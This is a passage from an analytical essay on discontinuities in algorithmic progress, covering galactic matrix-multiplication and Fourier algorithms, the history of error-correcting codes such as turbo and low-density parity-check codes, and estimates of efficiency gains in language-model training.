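| Ordinary | 3 | 10¹² | yes |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | sometimes |
| Coppersmith–Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | no |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.3712 | 3.1 × 10⁹ | no |
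| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ | no |

The constants are far from 1. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, who write about theoretical computer science, introduced the term "galactic algorithm" for methods like the last three. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithm and Cogentic's factoring bound also improve on earlier guarantees only for absurdly large inputs. Readers often can't tell from a theorem whether a method is galactic. For example, Dias and Lima note that OpenAI's preprint on 3-SAT gives no constants.

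The newest matrix multiplication method shows where such constants come from. OpenAI's October proof established that the exponent is at most 9/4 but did not give an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave one later that month. Its basic trick replaces *c* + 2 polynomial multiplications with *c* multiplications of slightly longer polynomials.

To multiply a polynomial *A* by each of *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, the algorithm first multiplies *A* by the differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on, where *z* is the variable. It then shifts these products and adds them up, which cancels everything except a piece at each end. The first piece gives *A* times *P*₁, from which the algorithm can work out the others one by one. It also uses the empty stretch between the two ends to get part of one more product with almost no extra computation.

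The best exponent this trick can approach is (3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*). With *c* = 2 that is 3, no better than the ordinary method. It is about 2.37 with *c* = 10 and 2.26 with *c* = 100, and approaches 2.25 only as *c* grows without limit. Getting near any of these values also requires repeating the trick in many variables and over many rounds. Strassen's recipe works on 2 by 2 grids of blocks, but this trick needs a gigantic grid before it saves any work, and Pass calls it galactic.

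The methods people can use are the ones for small matrices, and these have improved much more slowly. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve found a way to use 48 for complex numbers in 2025.

### The results of autumn 2026

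On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, including the matrix result. Others gave algorithms for the Fourier transform and for integer multiplication that take slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The multiplication algorithm disproves the limit of *n* log *n* that Schönhage and Strassen had expected. When Harvey and van der Hoeven reached *n* log *n*, the French research agency CNRS had said the remaining challenge was to prove that nothing could be faster.

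The new Fourier algorithm takes on the order of *n* × (log *n*)^(1−δ) steps, for a small positive δ. Others soon raised δ, and Yao and Liu got it to 0.0030201659, with a proof in Lean. Even if the constants were the same as for the FFT, that would save less than 1% of the steps at a billion samples, and halving the number of steps would require a number of samples about 2 × 10⁹⁹ digits long.

The constants are also far worse. The basic unit of Yao and Liu's construction handles calculations in at least 21^11,640 dimensions, a number with more than 15,000 digits. They raised δ by only 5.9 billionths over the previous result, and did so by making this unit larger, which probably moved any practical crossover further away.

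For integers, the first savings were smaller still. In mid-October, *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) raised the corresponding exponent to about 0.0000413 by removing 377,890 of the 177 million wires in a circuit that the method depends on. If the constants were equal, this would save about one step in 8,000 when multiplying billion-digit numbers. Within weeks, others had proposed constructions with an exponent near 0.003, though these rest on further assumptions. Even galactic algorithms can therefore improve gradually, through many small tricks.

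Early commentators agreed that none of this makes computers faster yet. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes a summary that calls both the integer and matrix results impractical. The summary adds that a usable version of the matrix result would matter a great deal, because matrix multiplication takes up most of the world's computing.

On November 24, OpenAI published limits on how much further such methods can go. It proved that the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times *n* × √(log *n*) operations in a standard kind of circuit, where each gate multiplies two earlier values by fixed weights and adds the results. The proof splits a small circuit into short paths, which link few inputs to each output, and long paths, which carry only a few independent combinations of the inputs. It then shows that no such mixture can produce the Fourier transform. OpenAI also built circuits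 in which the number of operations grows as *n* times a power of log *n*, with the power as close to one-half as one likes.

Ignoring constants, this limit allows a speedup over the FFT of at most √(log₂ *n*). That is about 3.6 times at 8,192 samples and 5.5 times at a billion, equivalent to four to five years of hardware progress. A second jump like the one in 1965 therefore seems impossible for exact transforms in this model, unless the constant in the limit is very small. The limit doesn't cover methods that give approximate answers or work only on signals with few frequencies.

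OpenAI proved that no exact algorithm for matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 2.25, so October's exponent is the best possible. Kasanmascheff reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value than by a proof of any lower bound above 2, the obvious minimum because the product has *n*² entries. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September that the exponent is 2, which OpenAI's Lean proof rules out.

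*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the limit doesn't provide a faster algorithm and won't change practical speeds. But the limit leaves much more room for improvement than the Fourier limit does. A related bound, which OpenAI has not formalized in Lean, is that multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, while the ordinary method uses a trillion. A practical method close to the bound would cut the number of multiplications by a factor of about 2,000, equal to 22 years of hardware progress. Nobody knows whether such a method exists for matrices of that size.

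## Error-correcting codes

In error correction, the limit came before the practical methods, whereas the limits on Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication came decades after the methods people use. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved how strong a signal must be for reliable communication, and engineers spent the next 45 years looking for practical methods that came close to this limit.

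An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. Shannon's paper mentioned one by a colleague, Richard Hamming, that adds three check bits to every four data bits. If the data bits are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the sender chooses the first check bit so that *a*, *b*, *c* and the check bit together contain an even number of 1s. The second check bit does the same for *a*, *b* and *d*, and the third for *a*, *c* and *d*. For the data 1011, the check bits are 0, 0 and 1, so the sender transmits 1011001.

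Suppose noise flips *b*, and 1111001 arrives. The first two groups now have an odd number of 1s, and the third still has an even number. Only *b* belongs to the first two groups but not the third, so the receiver flips it back. Each one-bit error produces a different pattern of failed checks, but two errors in the same block make the receiver decode it incorrectly.

Under Shannon's limit, no code can reliably send more than *W* log₂(1 + *S*) bits per second over a channel with a bandwidth of *W* hertz and a signal *S* times as strong as the noise. So sending *r* bits per second per hertz requires *S* to be greater than 2^*r* − 1. The signal has to be stronger than the noise to send one bit per second per hertz, and more than three times as strong to send two. Shannon also proved that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly work with *S* just above that minimum. But the obvious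 way to decode such a code is to compare the received signal with every possible message, and a block of 1,000 data bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible messages.

Engineers measure the distance from the limit in decibels (dB), or ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio. One decibel means 26% more power, and three decibels mean about twice the power.

### Forty-five years of small gains

People were paying for better codes by the 1960s. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) recounts that the company Codex opened in 1962 to sell them, and that the Pioneer 9 spacecraft carried the first one into space in 1968. Space agencies valued even a fraction of a decibel of improvement, because the alternatives were a bigger antenna, a stronger transmitter or less data. Makers of telephone modems also valued each decibel.

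NASA's standard code of the 1970s, developed for the Voyager spacecraft, came within 2.5 dB of the limit. It encodes the data twice, the second time with a convolutional code, which computes check bits continuously from the last few data bits. In the late 1980s Erik Paaske and Oliver Collins independently gained about 1 dB more by feeding the most reliable results back into the decoder and running it again.

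NASA soon needed this method. In April 1991, the main antenna of its Galileo spacecraft failed to open on the way to Jupiter. *A History of Channel Coding in Aeronautical Mobile Telemetry and Deep-Space Telemetry* (2024) puts the data rate through the small antenna at about 10 bits a second, compared with a planned 134,400. It credits better codes and linked ground antennas with raising the rate to between 40 and 160 bits a second.

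### Turbo codes

Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima presented *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* at a conference in Geneva in 1993. The paper reported a code that worked 0.7 dB from the Shannon limit. The transmitter sends the data with two sets of check bits. Two encoders produce these sets using the same simple convolutional code, but the second encoder reads the data in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set, and the two decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of each bit.

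Claude Berrou compares this to a crossword, in which solving the rows helps with the columns. In a small example, a grid has *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, and each row and column gets a check bit that makes its number of 1s even. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the row checks are 1 and 0 and the column checks are 0 and 1.

The receiver records each bit as a number, positive for a probable 1 and negative for a probable 0. The further the number is from zero, the clearer the signal. Suppose noise has flipped *a* and *b*, which arrive as weak signals of −1 and +1. The other data bits arrive as +4 and +3, the row checks as +5 and −4, and the column checks as −2 and +3.

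1. The row decoder estimates each data bit from the other two numbers in its row. If their signs differ, the bit should be 1, and if they match, it should be 0. The estimate is only as strong as the weaker number. For *a*, the other two are +1 and +5, so the estimate is −1. Adding it to the received value gives −2, which makes the error worse.
2. The column decoder does the same, starting from the received values plus the row estimates. For *a*, it uses *c*, which now stands at +7, and the column check, −2. The signs differ, so the estimate is +2 and the total for *a* rises to 0. The estimate for *b* is −3, which corrects it.
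3. The row decoder runs again, starting from the received values plus the column estimates. It leaves out its own earlier estimates, which would count the same evidence twice. Now *b* is −2 and the check is +5, so the new estimate for *a* is +2, which brings its total to +3.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Received | −1 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| After the rows | −2 | +2 | +7 | +7 |
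| After the columns | 0 | −1 | +5 | +5 |
| After the rows again | +3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |

All four bits are now right. A receiver that had rounded every signal to 0 or 1 at the start couldn't have done this, because an error in *c* would have made the same checks fail as an error in *d*. According to Costello and Forney, such rounding usually loses 2 to 3 dB.

A real turbo decoder uses much larger blocks and a more exact calculation than "the weaker number". Berrou and colleagues used blocks of 65,536 bits and 18 rounds of decoding.

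Many experts didn't believe the result. Some said the French team must have made a 3 dB error, a factor of two. According to *Closing In on the Perfect Code* (Guizzo, 2004), many didn't read the paper. Berrou was a circuit designer unknown to information theorists, and his evidence came from simulations in a field that relied on mathematics. Earlier codes had also needed far more computation for each step towards the limit, and by the late 1970s some researchers had concluded that reaching it was hopeless. Berrou himself had wondered every day after the first simulations in 1991 whether the program contained mistakes. Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

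### How big was the jump?

The table shows how far each method was from the limit, based on figures from Costello and Forney:

| Method | Date | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No code | – | 7.8 dB |
| NASA standard | 1977 | 2.5 dB |
| NASA standard with repeated decoding | about 1989 | about 1.5 dB |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 dB |
| Best low-density parity-check code, simulated | 2001 | 0.04 dB |

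The turbo code was 0.8 dB closer to Shannon's limit than the best earlier method. Between 1977 and 1989, the distance to the limit had shrunk by about 0.08 dB a year. In telephone modems, the gain from coding rose at a similar pace, from 3.5 dB in 1986 to 4.0 dB in 1994. If the distance had kept shrinking linearly, it would have reached the turbo code's 0.7 dB in about 1999, making the turbo code six years early. But that trend would also have crossed the limit in 2007, which is impossible. If the distance had shrunk by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 0.7 dB in about 2007, making the turbo code 14 years early.

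The second curve is more believable, and it puts the jump above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But both curves are based on only two earlier points, so the trend isn't clear enough to call the discontinuity robust.

Users who still had the NASA standard saw a larger jump, with the distance to the limit falling by 1.8 dB, or about 22 years of progress at the straight-line rate. The power they needed fell by slightly less, 1.6 dB or 31%, because the two codes send data at different rates and so have different limits. Guizzo gives a distance of 3.5 dB before turbo codes and 0.5 dB after, which would mean halving the power. That may be fair for codes in everyday use, but it overstates the improvement over the best earlier codes.

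The turbo code saved 8.9 dB compared with sending data without a code. The last 1.6 dB is 18% of that, or 7% if we count only the improvement on repeated decoding. Christiano's estimate that big jumps make up 10% of progress falls between these figures.

### Gallager's forgotten codes

Robert Gallager had worked out a very similar decoding method more than 30 years earlier, in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager 1962) describes codes in which each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. In one such code, every bit is in three checks and every check covers six bits. The decoder estimates each bit from the others in its checks, uses the results to improve its estimates of the neighbouring bits, and repeats. As in a turbo decoder, an estimate never goes back to the check it came from.

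The work per bit in each round doesn't depend on block length, which avoids the rapid growth in computation that made Shannon's random codes impractical. In one test, Gallager put 32 errors into each of 1,000 blocks of 504 bits, and the decoder repaired 974 of them. No other known code with the same data rate could correct so many errors with a reasonable amount of computation.

But each round of decoding took about 0.1 seconds on an IBM 7090, a large mainframe. At a typical 14 rounds per block, that machine could have decoded about 180 data bits a second. Slow computers also made it hard to measure how well the codes worked. If one block in 10,000 failed, finding a single failure would take about four hours of computing. Gallager therefore tested the codes mainly with enough noise to make failures common, and couldn't show how they performed at the low error rates users wanted.

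Codex had the rights to sell Gallager's codes but never seriously considered building them. In 1981 Michael Tanner generalised the codes and pointed out that the decoder would suit chips that do many calculations at once, but researchers largely forgot Tanner's paper too.

Soon after turbo codes appeared, David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, and Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at MIT, independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. MacKay and Neal (1996) found that these codes came almost as close to Shannon's limit as turbo codes. Other researchers then improved them by putting some bits in many more checks than others, which led to the 0.04 dB result in the table.

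Turbo codes came into use first, in third-generation mobile phones and, from 2003, in spacecraft. Low-density parity-check codes later spread to satellite television, Wi-Fi and 5G. One of their advantages was that Gallager's patents on them had expired, while France Télécom owned the patents on turbo codes.

### Could computers have run them sooner?

Slow hardware explains the first part of the delay. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a comparable machine in 1981 would have been about 700 times faster than Gallager's. It could have decoded roughly 130,000 bits a second, slightly more than Voyager's highest data rate. Longer blocks would have needed more memory, but not much more computation per bit.

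A similar estimate is possible for turbo codes. A convolutional decoder keeps track of every state the encoder could be in, and most of its work is updating these states. NASA's standard decoder tracked 64 states, and the one it built for Galileo could track 16,384. Each of Berrou's 18 rounds used two decoders with 16 states each. With a simplified method that Berrou's team was developing, each state took about twice as much work as in NASA's decoders. That comes to about 1,150 units of work per bit, 18 times as many as NASA's standard convolutional decoder. Hardware progress would have made up this difference by about 1985. (Costello and Forney consider the two codes about equally complex to decode, which would make turbo codes practical even earlier.)

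The turbo code also came closer to the Shannon limit, with about a fourteenth of the computation of one pass through Galileo's decoder. So NASA was already using more computation than a turbo code required. The main thing missing was the idea of having two simple decoders exchange estimates. A suitable algorithm for each decoder was published in 1974.

The avoidable delay was therefore probably 10 to 15 years, about as long as for Gomory's cuts and the fast Fourier transform. Costello and Forney say it is easy to see why people ignored Gallager's codes in the 1960s and 1970s, but much harder to see why they kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s. One likely reason is that most textbooks taught algebraic codes, which guarantee that any two encoded messages differ in many places. Gallager's method and turbo codes instead rely on probabilities and on codes that look random.

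Christiano's claim fits Gallager's discovery, which came before computers could make much use of it, but not the experience of users, who had wanted better codes for decades and then got a large improvement from a single paper. That improvement was also harder to foresee than the one from Gomory's cuts, even though much of the idea was already in print. Many researchers around 1960 believed that no simple decoder could work above the data rate at which the best practical method of the time broke down. Gallager disproved this in his 1962 paper, but three decades later many experts still assumed that a simple decoder so close to Shannon's limit had to be a mistake.

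## Language-model training

Like Gallager's codes, many of the ideas behind today's AI language models existed for decades before they succeeded. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them over billions of examples to improve the predictions. Researchers score the predictions by their loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. In this section, progress means reaching the same loss or test score with fewer arithmetic operations during training.

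### Which ideas waited for hardware

Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Backpropagation works out this effect for every parameter at once by going backwards through the calculation from the loss. It takes only a few times as long as making a prediction, whereas testing a million parameters separately would take a million predictions. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it for neural networks in 1986.

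By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using backpropagation to read handwritten digits. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes Andrej Karpathy's 2022 reproduction of that work. Karpathy kept the network the same size but modernised the training methods, which cut the error rate by 60%. Better methods would therefore have helped in 1989, but most of what neural networks can do today also needed more data and much faster machines.

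In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that processes a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step, learned gates control what the network keeps in the memory, what it erases and what it adds. LSTMs became the standard networks for language only in the mid-2010s, after researchers had started training on graphics processors.

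In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation system so that it could use any word of the original sentence as it translated, instead of relying only on a stored summary of the sentence.

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which drops the step-by-step memory and relies on attention. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In the sentence "The dog buried its bone, then dug it up", the model processes "it" by comparing the query for "it" with the key of each earlier word, which gives each of those words a score. If "bone" scores 2, "dog" scores 0 and the other words are ignored, the standard formula gives "bone" *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 88%, of the weight and "dog" 12%. The model then adds the values of "bone" and "dog", in those proportions, to the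 numbers that represent "it".

During training, a transformer can process a whole passage at once on a graphics processor, whereas an LSTM has to go through 999 tokens before it reaches the thousandth. But the number of comparisons the transformer makes grows with the square of the passage length. The transformer came three years after attention and about five years after training on graphics processors became common, so it became useful much sooner after its invention than backpropagation or the LSTM did.

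The mixture of experts is another old idea, from 1991. It sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that its success in large language models depended on ways to spread the sub-networks across many processors.

### An estimate of 22,000

Ho and colleagues estimated the total progress from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for the loss:

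L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants. The paper represents algorithmic progress by multiplying N and D by factors that grow at a fixed rate each year, as if newer models had more parameters and training text than they really do.

In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Later writers often date this figure to 2012–2023, the period the data cover. The data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and warned that some innovations might help only large models.

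Their formula also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the estimate. If companies with better algorithms collect less text because they can stay ahead without it, extra text will look less useful than it is, and some of the gains from more text will be counted as algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most text, the method will underestimate algorithmic progress. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the method returned 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

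Controlled experiments suggest the estimate is too high. They put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' data gave 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly improvement divided by β, so it could be nine times too high. Growth compounds, so cutting the rate to a ninth would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass. It covers only the data side of the formula, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who co-wrote the original study, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

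### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Component | Gain from the modern version |
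|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. The components that had changed since 2017 should have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave 1.33-fold. Swapping out one part of a finished design exaggerates how much that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

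Published estimates for the innovations they couldn't test add a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76 and leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Sanderson and colleagues had already suspected that scale was part of the answer. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for the same number of steps. Multi-query and sparse attention, two methods meant to reduce the resources that attention uses, had gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning they made training less efficient. In the larger model the gains were 0.93 and 0.96, so the loss of efficiency had nearly disappeared.

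Sanderson and colleagues classified rotary encoding and layer normalization as equally useful at every scale. Yet the combined gain from these two and a faster implementation of attention fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show how a small experiment can lead researchers to reject an idea that would help a large model or overrate one that wouldn't.

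### A gain that grows with the budget

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore better treated as a function of training compute than as a single number. If a transformer needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to reach the same loss as an LSTM trained with *C* operations, then *f*(*C*) is the transformer's gain at *C*. For a scale-dependent improvement, *f* rises with *C*.

Gundlach and colleagues measured this function by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text. They took 1.9 as the unavoidable loss and studied how the remaining loss fell with more computation. Ten times as much computation cut the remaining loss by about 14% for LSTMs and 19% for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used for training in 2017 gives a factor of about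 77.

They found one other scale-dependent change, the Chinchilla rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that when the budget grows tenfold, developers should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should instead grow to about 3.2 times their previous size. Kaplan's team got this wrong partly because they used small models.

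According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the mistake in Kaplan's rule barely improves training efficiency at 10¹⁹ operations, but improves it by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for 2023 budgets. These estimates assume that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which they often hadn't. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, a better balance than the rule advised. A Chinchilla-style model could still have matched it with about a third of the computation, according to the same loss formula. That gain equals about three years of hardware progress, and the correction came two years after GPT-3.

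At 2023 budgets, the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

Much of the apparent yearly progress may therefore have come from a single discovery that became more valuable as training budgets grew. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, which means no yearly progress by that measure.

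Later writers have mostly accepted this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reply from February 2026, argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. Its rough guess is that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that progress has brought larger gains at larger scales. It describes an extreme case in which capability equals computation times the smaller of computation and algorithmic quality. With 100 units of computation, raising quality from 10 to 100 would multiply capability by ten, and raising it further would have no effect.

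"Conclusively" is too strong, because the experiments used models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Epoch AI all but calls the extrapolation heroic, since it covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an earlier version of the study gave 91 instead of 77 for 2017, and a total of 21,400 by 2025. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes contributed most of the gain is more robust than the total.

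The comparison also uses only one kind of LSTM, with a single layer. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size tested, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and the gap could have been wider with longer passages, which transformers may use better than LSTMs.

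### Was the transformer a jump?

The estimates of what the transformer gained around 2017 differ by a factor of ten:

| Source | Compared with | Gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | older language models of several kinds | 7.2× (3.3 to 46) | 6 years |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Google's 2016 translation system | 9× | 6 years |
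| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | a 2014 translation system | 61× | 12 years |
| Sanderson and colleagues | the best earlier translation systems | 20–50× | 9–11 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a single-layer LSTM, by extrapolation | 77× | 13 years |

Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60, but that figure is for translation, and Ho and colleagues only quote it. Sanderson and colleagues' upper figure comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which combines several separately trained models. Ensembles use a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy.

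Most of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing the transformer with different earlier models. The 2014 translation system had no attention, but Google's 2016 system did. So a large part of the 61-fold gain probably came before the transformer, from attention and other improvements. The LSTM in the last row also lacks attention.

The 77-fold figure is also larger than any gain a user could have noticed in 2017. It is the extra computation an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained on a 2017 computation budget, and nobody was training LSTMs that large then. Training computation for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which puts a typical 2017 model at around 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The fitted curves imply that a transformer could have matched the loss of an LSTM trained at that scale with about a thirtieth of the computation. Christiano's two chess matches show the same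 pattern, with a larger gain at the newer program's scale.

A 30-fold gain equals about ten years of hardware progress, right at AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. But AI was improving much faster than hardware. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, so a 30-fold increase took about two and a half years, and the transformer moved the best achievable loss forward by roughly that much. In translation, dividing the total 61-fold gain by the transformer's ninefold gain suggests a sevenfold gain between 2014 and 2016. At that pace, the transformer's gain was worth a little over two years of progress. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different levels of accuracy.

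The transformer was therefore probably not a discontinuity in what the best models could do, but it was a large step in efficiency. Even Ho and colleagues' low estimate, a 7.2-fold gain, is about 20% of their total on a log scale, twice Christiano's guess for the average share of big jumps.

The timing also fits poorly with Christiano's view. Companies already ran translation services used by millions of people, and the new method, unlike the number field sieve, immediately beat the old one at the sizes they were using. The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers cross near 10¹³ operations, far below the training budgets of the 2010s. By 2013, when a typical budget was around 10¹⁶ operations, a transformer would have been about seven times as efficient as an LSTM.

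Researchers found the transformer only a few years after it could have been useful, which kept the jump in efficiency fairly small. By the same curves, if nobody had found it until 2023, developers using 1.3 × 10²² operations to train LSTMs could have cut their computation about 230-fold at once, equal to 16 years of hardware progress. Such a long delay was unlikely, because the idea would have become easier to spot as developers used more computation. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin.

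### Data and mixture of experts

Better training text may have contributed more than better model designs since 2019. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one model design and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained different combinations of the two, and scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Compared with the oldest versions, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain and the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain at 10¹⁹ operations.

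Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, which would imply a combined gain of 44-fold. Yet their joint estimate of 57% a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years, so the two gains seem to overlap, much as Gundlach and colleagues' components did. The balance between them might also differ at the frontier, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything.

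Full training costs follow a similar pattern. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a plausible split of 8-fold from data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering, none of which required a single big breakthrough.

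Mixture of experts may be a third scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, both growing with scale. These estimates differ widely, but either would make scale-dependent changes an even larger part of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, took about 2.8 million processor-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's similarly capable Llama 3.1 405B. That 11-fold difference also reflects other improvements, and the two companies used different chips.

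### Reasoning training

The largest advance since 2024 has been in reasoning. Developers give a trained language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved on mathematics and science tests about as much as they would have with ten times more training computation. These models cost more to run because they write much more before answering.

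A tenfold gain equals nearly seven years of hardware progress, but only about two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. Nobody has a reliable trend for this later stage of training, because companies publish little about how much computation they use for it. Epoch AI's best guess for all training progress combined is tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, had too few models at different scales to check whether the gains depend on scale.

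There are good reasons to think that reasoning training depends on the model already being fairly capable. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, 64 attempts will produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in ten tries, 64 attempts will almost always include a success. Millidge cites this as one reason the method began to work when it did, and Epoch AI thinks that using it on a model as small as GPT-2 would plausibly have been a waste of time. Reinforcement learning was already decades old by then. Reasoning training therefore fits Christiano's account better than the transformer does, although the evidence that its benefit keeps growing with scale is only suggestive so far.

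## What the cases and wider surveys show together

The eight cases contain twelve histories, because some cases cover several problems that progressed differently. In the table, "Valued from" gives the date of the earliest clear sign that people were putting money or serious effort into a problem. These dates could be off by several years.

| Problem | Key idea | Valued from | Gain at sizes then in use | When the idea came |
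|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | alpha-beta pruning, 1956 | about 1950 | up to 800×, with no earlier trend | with the need |
| Go | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | 1970 | not measured | after |
| SAT solving | clause learning, 1977, but in SAT solvers only from 1996 | about 1994 | 34× to 16,000× on hand-picked formulas | before, then unused |
| Factoring | number field sieve, 1988 | 1977 | at most 5× | after |
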